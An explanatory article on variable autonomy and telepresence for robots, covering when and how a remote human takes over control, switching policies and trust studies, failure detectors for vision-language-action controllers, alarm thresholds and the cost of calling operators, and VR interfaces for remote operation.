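# Variable autonomy and telepresence: remote human takeover when a robot cannot be trusted to act alone

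## What variable autonomy and telepresence are

Variable autonomy is a robot's ability to change how much it decides and does by itself during a task. For example, the robot's software may steer it across a room, a person may steer it through the next doorway, and the two may steer together in between. Telepresence lets that person work from somewhere else. The robot's cameras feed an immersive interface, often a virtual-reality headset, which makes the operator feel present where the robot is. Engineers combine the two for robots whose software does part of a job well but is unreliable at the rest.

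NEO, a humanoid household robot from 1X, is an example. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the launch announcement, promises that NEO will fold laundry and tidy shelves by itself, and that an owner can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it through any chore it doesn't yet know. *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article on the Czech technology site smartmania.cz, describes such a session. An employee in the United States puts on a headset, and the owner gives them access by voice or phone. The employee sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head and controls its body. Rings of light on the head change colour for as long as a human is in control.

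NEO's owner books the session in advance. Helping a robot that stalls halfway through loading a dishwasher is harder, because someone first has to find out that it has stalled. Warehouses have unplanned help of this kind. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks items from storage pods, calls for a human in the rare cases when it can't handle an item.

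The session with the expert is a takeover, in which a remote person assumes some or all control from the robot's own software. A handover is the transfer of control in either direction. While the expert drives, the session is teleoperation, meaning that a person directly controls the robot's movements from a distance. A joystick and a flat screen are enough for teleoperation, but the immersive headset makes it telepresence. Remote assistance falls short of a takeover because the robot keeps control of its own movements while the remote person only advises or approves, for example by confirming that the robot has found the right cup.

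A level of autonomy is one setting on the range from full human control to full robot control. Senft, Hagenow and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation*, divide the range into direct control, semi-autonomy and "teleprogramming", in which operators write a long program and the robot runs it alone. With shared control added, the main settings look like this:

| Arrangement | What the person does | What the robot's software does | Example |
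|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Commands every movement | Carries out the commands | Remote surgery |
| Shared control | Steers continuously | Adjusts or completes the same movement | A hospital robot that carries an object while a patient steers |
| Supervisory control | Sets goals, watches, intervenes | Executes | A drone flying to a waypoint |
| Teleprogramming | Writes the plan beforehand | Executes it for hours without a human | A Mars rover's working day |

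A robot with variable autonomy can move between such settings while it works.

### Sheridan's supervisor

The idea goes back to work on supervisory control by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. The National Research Council's *Telerobotics* (1995), a survey chapter that draws on Sheridan throughout, explains the term by analogy with human staff. A supervisor gives directives, subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary, and the supervisor has to infer from the summaries what is happening. The more capable the subordinates, the less the supervisor needs to be involved. In robotics, a person gives a computer goals, constraints and plans from time to time, and the computer controls the machine through its own sensors and motors.

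The chapter lists five functions for the supervisor: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening, and learning from experience. Intervening takes four forms, from least to most drastic: adjusting a parameter while the automation continues, reprogramming the machine after it comes to a normal stop, taking over manual control after a failure, and aborting. Takeover depends on monitoring, which includes detecting and diagnosing abnormalities.

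Sheridan's scheme suited robots that weren't good enough to work alone. In 1995, the National Research Council remarked that many robotics researchers had turned to telerobotics "partly out of frustration". Contreras, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2025), in *A mini-review on mobile manipulators with Variable Autonomy*, surveyed 38 papers on robots that can both drive around and handle objects, and concluded that human intervention is still essential in uncertain environments.

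Search and rescue shows why variable autonomy and telepresence belong in one design. Schneider and Wildermuth (2016), in *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark*, found that rescue robots in practice were either teleoperated or semi-autonomous. They also describe a mode, at the time only experimental, in which a robot searches a bounded area by itself, then stops and alerts its operator when it finds something. The operator may then have to talk with a trapped person or clear debris, and a feeling of being there would probably help a good deal. For hazardous work like this, Contreras and colleagues propose developing both variable autonomy that covers a robot's base and arm together, which most research has treated separately, and virtual-reality interfaces that reduce the operator's mental load. These are research directions, and their review reports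 no trial of the two combined.

### Trading control and sharing it

Under traded control one party drives at a time. Under shared control both do at once. A simple formula makes the difference exact. Let *h* be the velocity that the person commands, *r* the velocity that the robot's software proposes, and *α* the person's weight, a number from 0 to 1. The robot then moves at

*v* = *αh* + (1 − *α*)*r*.

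In traded control, *α* is always 0 or 1, and a handover switches it from one to the other. In shared control, *α* can take any value between 0 and 1, so both commands shape the movement at once.

Blending two safe commands can produce an unsafe one. Suppose a robot is heading for a pillar, and the person steers left around it while the software steers right. Either command alone would clear the pillar, but their average drives the robot into it. Trading avoids this problem, but at each handover somebody who wasn't driving suddenly has to drive. The parties can also share control by dividing the variables between them. The National Research Council used "shared control" in this sense, to mean that the person directly controls some variables and supervises the rest. The hospital robot in the table works this way. The patient chooses the direction and the robot manages the object, so *α* in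 the formula is 1 for heading and 0 for grip.

Authors use these terms in very different ways. Contreras and colleagues separate systems that change autonomy from systems that share it, but they count supervisory control as sharing because the human and robot work on the task together. The narrower definition of sharing, in which the human's and the robot's commands determine the movement at the same moment, excludes supervisory control. Research has also focused more on sharing. A Google Scholar search by Contreras and colleagues, covering 2018 to mid-2024, returned 235 results for mobile manipulators with "shared autonomy" and 24 with "variable autonomy".

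Their classification also distinguishes systems by who may change the level of autonomy. In some systems only the human may, in others only the machine, and in mixed-initiative control either can. This matters a lot for takeovers, because if only the human can start one, the human has to be watching, and if only the robot can, no one will take over when its software fails to detect a fault.

### Why neither extreme suffices

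The most capable robots for handling objects now run on learned controllers. Many of these controllers are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. They work best in situations that resemble their training. Rivière and Denain cite the company Physical Intelligence, whose robots folded T-shirts and shorts 95% of the time and harder items such as jeans 75%. More broadly, they found in February 2026 that developers rarely demonstrate that a robot's skills carry over to new objects and places, and that nobody should assume they do without a test.

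Newer results are better but still far from dependable. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, the robot maker Figure announced in September 2026 that its humanoids had completed 56% of household trials in 30 homes that were not part of their training. A comparison model without Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. Figure ran the trials itself, though the test was fairly strict because only whole tasks counted as successes. The improvement from 9% to 56% is a reason not to treat present limits as permanent, but a household relying on such a robot today would still need a way to handle the tasks it fails to complete, which made up 44% of these trials.

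One drawback of having a person drive the robot all the time is fatigue. Schneider and Wildermuth describe an operator who must interpret the video feed continuously while steering around obstacles and controlling the motors. Operators in Japan who were preparing for work at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant informally told Contreras and colleagues that the job demanded constant alertness, and that repetition and communication delays made it harder.

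Teleoperation can also be slow. smartmania.cz reports that in an early press trial of NEO, with a human in a headset controlling everything it did, the robot took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A takeover replaces the software's judgement with a person's, but the person still depends on the robot's hands, balance and cameras.

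A rescue robot also needs a two-way connection that is continuous, secure and quick, usually with enough bandwidth for live video. Schneider and Wildermuth point out that wireless links become unreliable inside buildings, metal structures and areas of high radiation. Cables are an alternative, but they snag. Even when the connection holds, latency causes harm. Latency is the delay between an event at the robot and the operator seeing it, or between a command and its execution. The National Research Council gives a range from a few milliseconds for computation to seconds over multiple satellite links, and warns that delay can make a system with force feedback dangerously unstable. The operator feels a contact late and pushes back late, so each correction can amplify the last. The link can also fail altogether. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* mentions a Tesla robot that collapsed on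 camera after its operator apparently disconnected.

A fixed, intermediate level of autonomy can help the operator, but it doesn't suit every situation. Drawing Board, an interface built by Senft and colleagues, comes close to this approach. Operators draw on a live video image to specify short sequences of actions, such as picking up or loosening, then wait while the robot executes them. Eighteen people with some programming experience did complex handling tasks with little training, a few of them from the other side of the world, and they preferred the system to more direct interfaces. The study is small, but it supports the claim that short stretches of autonomy relieve the operator and tolerate a poor connection. It also shows the limits of a fixed level, since the robot can't execute an action outside its vocabulary, and longer sequences give the operator less chance to react to a surprise.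 The same robot may need direct control for one task and have to act without any when the connection fails later that afternoon.

### Three reasons for distrust

A robot may not be trusted to act alone because it lacks a skill, because it cannot tell when it is failing, or because nobody has shown it to be safe. Human takeover helps much more with some of these problems than with others.

Takeovers are best suited to cases where the robot lacks a skill. If NEO's software has no routine for a chore, a person who knows how to do it can do it through the robot. A human operator won't help much if the robot's hands can't grip the object or its cameras can't show it.

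Undetected failure is worse. Rivière and Denain examined a demonstration in which a humanoid waters plants somewhat randomly, sometimes onto the leaves, and visibly spills water on the floor. If the software of such a robot never checks where the water lands, the robot will finish the routine without alerting anyone. An experimental excavator in the review by Contreras and colleagues can request an operator when it estimates a low probability of success, but this safeguard is only as reliable as the estimate. If the software estimates a 90% chance of success when the true chance is 30%, the excavator keeps digging. A remote operator can correct a failure that the robot has missed only if something else raises the alarm, such as a separate monitor or a person who is watching.

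Missing proof of safety is a different problem again, because the robot may in fact be good. By a standard statistical rule, *n* trials without a failure are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in a thousand therefore takes some 3,000 flawless trials, in conditions like those of actual use. The best long runs have been on narrow tasks. Rivière and Denain report that a robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a success rate of 99.4%. That is impressive, but it is little evidence of how the same robot would behave near a toddler.

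Having a remote operator on call does not directly fill this gap, but it changes the claim that needs proof from "the robot rarely fails" to "the robot and its operator together catch failures in time". The new claim may be easier to prove for a slow robot in a fenced yard. It could easily be harder for a robot among people, because it depends on human attention and network quality as well as software. Meeting the legal demand for meaningful human control involves the same difficulty.

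### The chain behind every takeover

For a takeover to work, five things have to happen in order:

1. Notice. The robot, a monitor or a person detects that something is wrong, or soon will be.
2. Connect. An available operator gets a working link to the robot.
3. Understand. The operator gains situation awareness, that is, knowledge of what is around the robot, what it is doing and what will happen next.
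4. Act. The operator's commands reach the robot in time and do what the operator intended.
5. Return control. The robot's software resumes from the state in which the operator left things, and somebody checks that it can.

Senft and colleagues describe the operator's job as gaining awareness, deciding, giving directions and evaluating the outcome, which corresponds to the middle of this list. A takeover also requires noticing and connecting because the operator wasn't already controlling the robot. Sheridan's supervisor was already at the console and so had less need of a connecting step.

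A takeover fails if any of its five links fails, however well the others work. An excellent headset doesn't help if no alarm goes off, or if the alarm goes off while every operator is busy. If each link worked in 95% of cases, independently of the others, the whole takeover would succeed in about 77% (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). At 99% per link, it would succeed in about 95%, which is still modest for a safeguard.

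Delays also add up along the chain. Amazon's Proteus, a warehouse robot that moves loads of up to 400 kg, travels at roughly 4 km/h, according to Rivière and Denain. If noticing, connecting and understanding took ten seconds in total, it would cover about 11 metres before the operator's first command. It could stop and wait, provided that stopping is a safe state, one that the robot can enter and hold without human help while doing little or no harm. Stopping is usually safe for a cart in an empty aisle, but a humanoid holding a pan of hot oil can't wait as easily.

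## Deciding when a human should take over

A takeover starts with detecting that the robot needs help. Switching can be human-initiated, robot-initiated or mixed-initiative, depending on whether the human, the robot or both can change the level of autonomy. With mixed initiative, each can catch problems the other misses, but their decisions can also conflict.

The main advantage of human-initiated switching is that operators can anticipate problems. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, give three reasons why operators switch: they have a preferred level of autonomy and drift back to it, they see something in the situation that calls for a change, or performance has dropped. An operator who sees the robot's laser readings getting noisy may take control before the robot makes a mistake, whereas software that measures only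 performance can't respond until after the mistake.

According to *Robot Health Indicator* (2023), human-initiated switching gives better results than other forms of variable autonomy when people navigate unknown environments remotely, but it also increases mental workload because the operator has to keep checking whether to switch. The paper proposes a visual cue to the robot's condition, which makes the check quicker but still requires the operator's attention.

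### A switcher tuned to operators' habits

Chiou and colleagues wanted software that could share this job. Their small wheeled robot has two levels of autonomy. In teleoperation, the operator drives it with a joypad, and in autonomy, the operator clicks on a map and the robot drives to that spot.

The switcher needs a measure of how well the drive is going, whoever is driving. It gets one from a navigation planner that runs in the background and constantly computes how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal. The planner knows the fixed map but ignores sensor noise and unmapped obstacles, so its answer is an optimistic ideal. At each update *t*, the switcher subtracts the robot's actual speed from the ideal speed to get a gap, *e_t*. It then smooths the gaps, because a single one may be noise:

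*E_t* = *αe_t* + (1 − *α*)*E*_{*t*−1}.

The number *α* sets how much the newest gap counts toward the smoothed error. Chiou and colleagues used *α* = 0.06, and their switcher changed the level of autonomy when the smoothed error rose above 0.07 m/s. A single bad reading of 0.1 m/s therefore adds only 0.006 m/s to the error. If the error starts from zero and the gap stays at 0.1 m/s, the error after *t* updates is 0.1 × (1 − 0.94^*t*), which crosses the threshold at the 20th update. A constant gap of 0.07 m/s or less never crosses it. A gap of 0.1 m/s, which corresponds to a robot making no progress, is the largest the switcher can register, because the robot's acceleration limits keep each new speed within 0.1 m/s of the current one.

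The team chose both *α* and the threshold to match how people switched. In an earlier study, *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) had let operators switch whenever they liked. The team replayed those drives through the switcher with many combinations of *α* and threshold. They kept the pair whose switches came closest in time to the operators' own, with a penalty for every switch that matched none of them. The threshold is therefore roughly the point at which a typical operator chose to switch.

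In a pilot, this version switched control so often that Chiou and colleagues judged it intrusive and impractical. A threshold on speed alone treats an operator who has turned away to do something else the same as one who is carefully backing the robot out of a corner. The rule also applies to whoever is in control, so if an unmapped box slows the human and the software equally, control can pass back and forth between them.

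The second version used fuzzy logic, which replaces a sharp cut-off with overlapping categories. An error of 0.07 m/s, for example, counts as partly "medium" and partly "large". The switcher then applies three rules:

- If the error is small or medium, don't switch.
- If the error is large and the robot isn't reversing, switch.
- If the error is large and the robot is reversing, don't switch, because whoever is driving is probably trying to get out of a tight spot.

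The overlapping categories seem to have made little difference. With the values that Chiou and colleagues published, "large" starts to outweigh "medium" at about 0.074 m/s, and a constant gap of 0.1 m/s takes 22 updates to reach that point instead of 20. Most of the improvement probably came from the rule about reversing. The switcher also waits a couple of seconds after each switch before it can switch again.

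### The switcher in a maze and in an office building

Chiou and colleagues tested the fuzzy version twice. They measured workload with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which higher scores mean a task felt more demanding.

| Experiment | Who could switch | Mean time (s) | NASA-TLX | Switches per drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 16 people | Operator only | 418.5 | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| | Software only | 392.3 | 28.9 | 3.1 |
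| | Both | 374.2 | 33.2 | 13.6 (1.3 by software) |
| Real robot, 12 people | Nobody (teleoperation) | 366.3 | 38.9 | None |
| | Operator only | 327.9 | 25.9 | 9.1 |
| | Both | 349.5 | 29.9 | 15.1 (3.4 by software) |

In the simulation, people drove a robot through a maze and back. In one area, artificial laser noise hampered the robot's own navigation. In another, the operator had to say whether pairs of drawn objects were the same object rotated, which made it hard to drive. Mixed-initiative control gave the fastest drives, 44 seconds quicker than human-initiated switching, and a clearly lower workload.

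Chiou and colleagues accept that learning may have affected the result. The human-initiated drives came from the 2016 experiment, and the same 16 people returned seven months later to try the other two modes in an identical maze, so they had already had practice. It's also hard to credit the software with the whole 44-second difference, because under mixed-initiative control it made only 1.3 switches per drive, and none for four people. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) also reports evidence that human-initiated and mixed-initiative control perform equally in pure navigation.

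The comparison between software-only switching and mixed initiative is more trustworthy, because people tried both when they returned, in varying order. Letting the operator switch as well as the software saved 18 seconds but made the task feel slightly harder. When only the software could switch, three switches per drive were enough to get through the maze, so many of the ten or so switches made when only the operator could switch were probably unnecessary.

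*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (Arie, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2025) directly compared human-initiated and robot-initiated switching. Participants alternated between remotely driving a robot through a simulated office and monitoring it, while also doing a second task. Robot-initiated switching was more efficient and reduced workload, as in the maze, but operators had poorer situation awareness than when they initiated the switches themselves. This trade-off is awkward for a takeover service, because the robot hands over the hardest situations to a person who has been following it less closely.

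The second experiment by Chiou and colleagues removed the seven-month gap. Every participant tried every mode, in rotated order, with a real robot on one floor of a university building. The robot had to visit three areas, where operators looked for hazard signs and for stuffed animals representing victims (a meerkat for a living victim, a teddy bear for a dead one). Operators then marked what they had found on a floor plan. Shiny surfaces interfered with the laser, a box that wasn't on the map narrowed an office entrance, and the Wi-Fi in one office was weak.

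Human-initiated switching was 38 seconds faster than pure teleoperation, which is good evidence that the ability to switch is useful. Mixed-initiative control fell between the two, and its difference from either wasn't statistically significant. With 12 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, but it doesn't support adding the automatic switcher.

The operators and the software had been overriding each other. For example, an operator would edge closer to a hazard sign to read it. The planner's goal was still the middle of the room, so the speed gap grew and the switcher changed to autonomy. The operator hadn't finished and switched straight back. The pause after each switch was too short to prevent this. Participants said they generally trusted the switcher but sometimes found it intrusive, and some thought it redundant because switching by hand was easy enough.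 Drives in which the software switched more often also took longer (a correlation of 0.68). The conflicts may have slowed people down, or slower drivers may have triggered the switcher more often.

Chiou and colleagues trace the conflict to two assumptions in their design: that the operator is willing to give or receive control, and that whoever receives it can fix the problem. Both assumptions fail when the operator is pursuing a goal that the software has no information about. They suggest that future switchers predict what the operator is trying to do, or negotiate with the operator, so that an operator in the middle of a manoeuvre could refuse to hand over control. I would add that a speed gap can show that the current driver is slow without showing that the other would do better.

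All of these operators used a laptop screen and a joypad, without a virtual-reality headset, and dealing with an unwanted switch took them one button press. It would take far more effort if a remote operator had to put on a headset and get their bearings in an unfamiliar kitchen, so a telepresence service should tolerate fewer needless switches than these experiments did.

### Trust and the timing of a switch

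Operators switch control modes based partly on how far they trust the software, not on performance alone. In the simulated maze, people who switched often under human-initiated control also switched often under mixed initiative (a correlation of 0.85), and how often they switched was unrelated to how well they performed.

An operator who trusts the robot too little takes over early or never gives up control. At Fukushima Daiichi, operators drove the robots entirely by hand even though the robots had various autonomous abilities, and Chiou and colleagues attribute this to lack of trust. Lost trust also returns slowly. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment by Desai and colleagues in which the robot's reliability dropped and then recovered. Participants took longer to switch back to autonomy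 than they had taken to switch away from it.

People who trust a robot too much take over too late. One participant in the maze said that "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful". This attitude was reasonable with a switcher that worked, and it let people concentrate on the second task. But it would be dangerous if the robot drove to the wrong place at exactly the ideal speed.

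Chiou and colleagues gave 20 people five drives each. Ten used human-initiated switching and ten used mixed initiative. In the mixed-initiative group, trust in the robot rose from 4.6 to 4.9 on a five-point scale between the first drive and the last, and people's sense that they and the robot understood each other rose from 4.15 to 4.8. Those who reported better understanding made fewer switches and finished faster. Ten people per group is very few for correlations like these, but they suggest that operators should learn what the switcher reacts to, which is different from learning to trust it. Trust was close to the top of the scale after a single drive, so the scores can't show whether anyone trusted the robot too much.

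### Detecting that a learned controller is failing

A wheeled robot's planner can calculate how fast the robot should be going, but a vision-language-action model folding a shirt has no such reference. The detectors that researchers built for these models in 2025 and 2026 therefore rely on other signs, mostly in the model's proposed movements or internal activations.

In ensemble disagreement, an established method, a developer trains several copies of a controller and compares their outputs. If the outputs differ widely, the situation is probably unlike anything in the controllers' training. Running several copies of a large model takes a lot of computation, so newer detectors look for disagreement within a single model. Many VLAs predict a "chunk", a short run of future movements, execute the first few and then predict again. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) describes STAC, a detector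 that samples several chunks and measures how much they conflict where they overlap in time.

This approach can miss failures in which a model is consistently wrong. Ma and colleagues inspected failed attempts by three VLAs. π0 commonly repeated the same unsuccessful grasp, and in such failures each action chunk agrees closely with the last. OpenVLA tended to freeze, which also produces little disagreement. Only π0-FAST, which often swung its arm about, failed in a way that should be easy to detect from disagreement.

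Learned detectors avoid this by training on examples of failure. At each step, a small network takes the VLA's internal activations as input and outputs a failure score before the robot moves. *SAFE* (2025) introduced such a detector. According to Ma and colleagues, its training labels covered whole attempts, so if the robot reached correctly for a cup and then dropped it, the reaching counted as failure too. They instead marked when the robot first clearly went wrong. To save labour, they first trained the detector on rough automatic signs of failure, such as frozen or erratic movement, and then marked only 15% of the attempts at the training tasks.

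They report the results as AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen failing moment higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50%. For π0, on tasks outside the detector's training, the simpler version of their detector reached 90.5% and its SAFE counterpart 76.6%. For OpenVLA, on such tasks, the best version of their detector reached 66.5%, which was no improvement on the 67.7% reached by the best version of SAFE. A detector's performance evidently depends a lot on which model it monitors.

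For a takeover, a detector also has to be early. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, took this as their goal. They define the onset of a failure as the moment when the robot makes an obvious mistake, or when its progress stalls so badly that it needs an intervention. Their detector, VLA-TuG, trains only on what comes before the onset, on the theory that later data teach it what a failed attempt looks like rather than what leads up to one. They scored it by the share of failures that it caught by the onset, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%:

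| Test | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks | SAFE (recurrent version), new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long simulated tasks, controller π0.5 | 75.1% | 47.9% | 34.9% |
| Simulated tasks, whole skill withheld | 67.8% | 39.0% | 30.1% |
| Real robot | 47.6% | 25.8% | 25.1% |

A detector that tossed a weighted coin at the start of each task would score 20% on this measure. VLA-TuG scores much higher in simulation. In the benchmark behind the table's second row, it did no better than SAFE when the new tasks closely resembled the training tasks, but it outperformed SAFE as the tasks became less alike. On a real robot doing a new task, it scores barely above 20%. The exact figures are uncertain because the real-robot test involved only eight tasks and the team had an AI model, Gemini, label the onsets from video. Still, the result matters because a household robot will most need its alarm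 when doing new tasks in real homes.

The usual measures of these detectors don't show how many seconds of warning they give. Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm as early if it comes at or before the failure's onset. In one of their simulated benchmarks, one controller step lasts 0.4 seconds, so an "early" alarm may precede the failure by less than half a second. Ma and colleagues report that at their best setting the average alarm came before the average onset. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) measures detection time as the fraction of the attempt that has elapsed at the first alarm.

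A remote operator who needs ten seconds to connect and look around can't prevent a failure on half a second's notice, so the alarm has to stop the robot before it calls the human. In demonstrations by Podolinsky and colleagues, the robot paused when the failure score crossed the threshold, then continued and succeeded after a small correction to its arm. The corrections came from simple rules and an expert model, and the demonstrations don't measure how often this works. A remote human could make the same corrections if the robot can safely pause at that point in the task.

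### Where to set the alarm

A failure score isn't a probability, so a developer has to decide how high it must go before the alarm sounds. Most of the recent detectors use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the threshold from past data. Suppose a developer records the highest failure score from each of 99 successful attempts and sorts the scores in ascending order. If the 95th score becomes the threshold, the next successful attempt has at most a 5% chance of setting off a false alarm.

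Scores also drift during a normal task, so a threshold that suits the beginning may be wrong near the end. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) therefore sets the threshold at each moment to the average score of successful attempts at that moment, plus a margin.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, not missed failures, so even a detector that output random numbers would satisfy it. It also holds only if new attempts resemble the recorded ones. Podolinsky and colleagues checked how much this matters by repeating an experiment 14 times with different tasks or random starting points. A common conformal method met its false-alarm target in 57 to 71% of repetitions on familiar tasks, and in at most 21% on new ones.

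Their own procedure uses both failed and successful attempts, and sets a threshold only if it can certify both a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum rate of early detections. In 4 to 7 of the 14 repetitions, depending on the target, it set no threshold. When it did set one, the detector met the false-alarm target on new tasks in 40 to 86% of cases. This is still unreliable, but withholding a threshold is useful because a company that learns before deployment that its detector can't meet the target can keep a person watching, or keep the robot away from that task.

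Combining detectors can reduce missed failures. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) sounds an alarm if either of two detectors crosses its threshold. If each caught 60% of failures and gave false alarms on 5% of good attempts, independently of the other, the pair would catch 84% of failures and give false alarms on nearly 10% of good attempts. Whether the pair is better than a single detector depends on how much harm failures do and how much work each call makes for the human operator.

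### When calling a human pays

Let *p* be the probability that the robot will fail if nobody intervenes, and *q* the probability that the task will fail even after a human takes over. Let *C_f* be the cost of a failure and *C_h* the cost of a call, including the operator's time and the interruption. Leaving the robot alone has an expected cost of *pC_f*. Calling costs *C_h* for certain, plus an expected *qC_f* for the cases in which the human fails too. Calling is therefore cheaper when *pC_f* > *C_h* + *qC_f*, which means when

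*p* > *q* + *C_h*/*C_f*.

Suppose a failure is 50 times as bad as a call to the operator. If the operator fails 5% of the time, the robot should call whenever its own risk of failure exceeds 0.05 + 1/50 = 0.07, or 7%. If a poor camera view or a slow connection raises the operator's failure rate to 15%, this threshold rises to 17%. A worse interface therefore justifies fewer calls. A robot with a 10% risk of failure, for example, should call at the lower threshold but not at the higher one.

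The costs matter just as much. If the failure is a dropped plastic cup that costs 10, the call's cost of 2 is ten times as large relative to the failure, and the threshold for calling the better operator rises from 7% to 25%. The robot should therefore call much sooner when carrying a pan of hot oil than when carrying a cup, even if its chance of failing is the same.

The rule also shows that the speed-based switcher was incomplete, because it in effect used only *p*. The value of *q* depends on what has gone wrong, since a person can often find a better angle for a grasp but can't repair a broken gripper. VLA-TuG tries to predict the type of failure, and Podolinsky and colleagues suggest using this prediction to choose between stopping, retrying and handing over to a human. On new real-robot tasks, however, its first guess was only 8% more accurate than always naming the most common type.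 *q* also rises as time runs out, so a robot that waits until it is nearly certain of failing may call a person too late for them to do much. Some designs don't estimate *p* and instead tie the switch to a phase of the task, such as contact with an object.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if failures are rare. For example, suppose a robot fails at 2% of its tasks, and its detector catches 95% of failures but gives false alarms on 5% of successes. Over 1,000 tasks, the detector would catch 19 of the 20 failures and give false alarms on 49 of the 980 successes, so 49 of its 68 alarms, about 72%, would be false. All the detectors in the tests above were much less accurate than this on new tasks.

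Podolinsky and colleagues make the same calculation for their own detector and conclude that at least 58 to 71% of its alarms are true. Their tests contained many failures, partly because they added harder tasks to get enough of them, and frequent failures raise the share of alarms that are true. If a household robot failed at 44% of its tasks, as Figure's humanoids did in the trials described earlier, about 94% of the alarms from a detector with the same 95% figures would be true.

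Calls to the operator can be worth making even when most alarms are false. When 72% are false, each alarm still means a 28% risk of failure, which is above both the 17% threshold and the 7% threshold in the example with the better operator. By this arithmetic, the operator should answer every alarm. But people who find nothing wrong seven times out of ten may well start to answer slowly or look only briefly, which raises *q* and with it the threshold at which a call is worth making.

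Calling an operator becomes harder to justify as the robot improves. If the robot fails at only 0.2% of its tasks and the detector stays the same, about 96% of alarms are false. The risk of failure after an alarm is then less than 4%, which is below the 7% threshold, so calls are not worthwhile even with a good operator and a good interface. To make them worthwhile again, the developer would have to roughly halve the detector's false-alarm rate, from 5% to about 2.5%, without letting it miss more failures.

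## What the remote operator sees, feels and commands

The person who answers an alarm must use an interface to understand the scene and then act through the robot's body. A poor interface raises *q*, the probability that the task fails even after a human takes over.

The operator and the robot form a loop. The cameras send a picture, the operator moves a hand in response, the robot moves, and the cameras send a new picture. Every step takes time and loses information:

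| Step | Source of delay | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras capture the scene | The interval between frames | Anything out of view or behind an object |
| Software compresses and sends the images | Encoding and network travel | Fine detail, sometimes whole frames |
| The headset draws the view | Head tracking and drawing | Much of the operator's side vision |
| The operator moves a hand | Human reaction time | Touch, weight and often sound |
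| Software turns the hand's pose into joint angles | Network travel and computation | Movements that the robot's arm can't copy |
| Motors move the arm | Inertia and speed limits | Small, fast corrections |

*Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* (Zaman, ElSayed and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical setup, in which people wearing headsets guided a four-legged robot through a maze. An onboard computer shrank and compressed each video frame before sending it over Wi-Fi. The video ran at 15 frames a second, so a new frame arrived every 67 milliseconds. Even without network delay, the robot could move over 3 cm between frames at its top speed of 0.5 m/s.

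Good local equipment keeps the rest of the loop short. *Teleopit* (2026) reports delays of about 50 to 150 ms between a movement and the first visible response, measured on four separate paths through a system for controlling a humanoid over Wi-Fi. Light travels roughly 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so 10,000 km between operator and robot adds at least 100 ms to every round trip.

### Ways to show the remote scene

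The most direct design is live stereo video. Two cameras on the robot supply one picture for each eye, which gives the operator a sense of depth, and motors turn the cameras to follow the operator's head. The picture is sharp and the control is intuitive, but the view can't turn until the cameras do. According to *Vision in Action* (2025), consumer headsets respond to head movements in under 10 ms, but the robot adds its own delay, and the mismatch between head movement and picture can cause motion sickness.

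People are sensitive to even short delays of this kind. Penner (2026), in *Perceptual Requirements for Low-Latency Head-Mounted Displays*, tested headsets, without a robot, on groups of 27 and 30 people. Performance was best at a delay of 2 ms and declined as the delay rose to 29 ms, the longest tested. A motorised camera at the far end of a network will almost always have a delay longer than 29 ms.

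Showing the operator a reconstructed scene keeps the view from lagging behind their head movements. Depth cameras measure the distance to each visible surface, and software turns the measurements into a point cloud, a set of coloured dots in three-dimensional space. The headset draws the dots together with a model of the robot, whose joints follow the real ones. When the operator's head moves, the headset redraws the scene at once from the data it already has. *Vision in Action* uses this method, and the robot's head follows more slowly to collect new data. The dots may be slightly out of date, and surfaces that no camera has seen are missing.

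Depth cameras often cover only a small part of the room. *Improving Remote Environment Visualization through 360 6DoF Multi-sensor Fusion for VR Telerobotics* (Sumigray, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that adds a 360-degree camera and uses a neural network to estimate depth from its images, so an operator can check behind the robot before backing up. The paper remarks, based on informal trials, that the estimated depth made the view less nauseating than plain stereo images.

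In *PUPPET*, Vats, Groshev and colleagues (2026) went further and replaced the pictures with a virtual copy of their laboratory. Motion-capture cameras tracked the robot and the object it had to move, and the copy followed their movements with a delay of about 7 ms. This loses a different kind of information, because the copy contains only what somebody modelled or put a tracking marker on. Anything else that entered the laboratory would not appear in it.

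The operator can also place goals in the reconstructed scene. *Semi-Autonomous Planning and Visualization in Virtual Reality* (LeMasurier, Allspaw and Yanco, 2021) describes an interface in which the operator puts copies of the robot's gripper where the real gripper should go and sets how far it should open at each point. A goal beyond the arm's reach turns orange. Planning software then works out the movement, and a turquoise copy of the robot shows it. The operator can approve, change or reject the plan, and the real robot stays still until the operator approves one.

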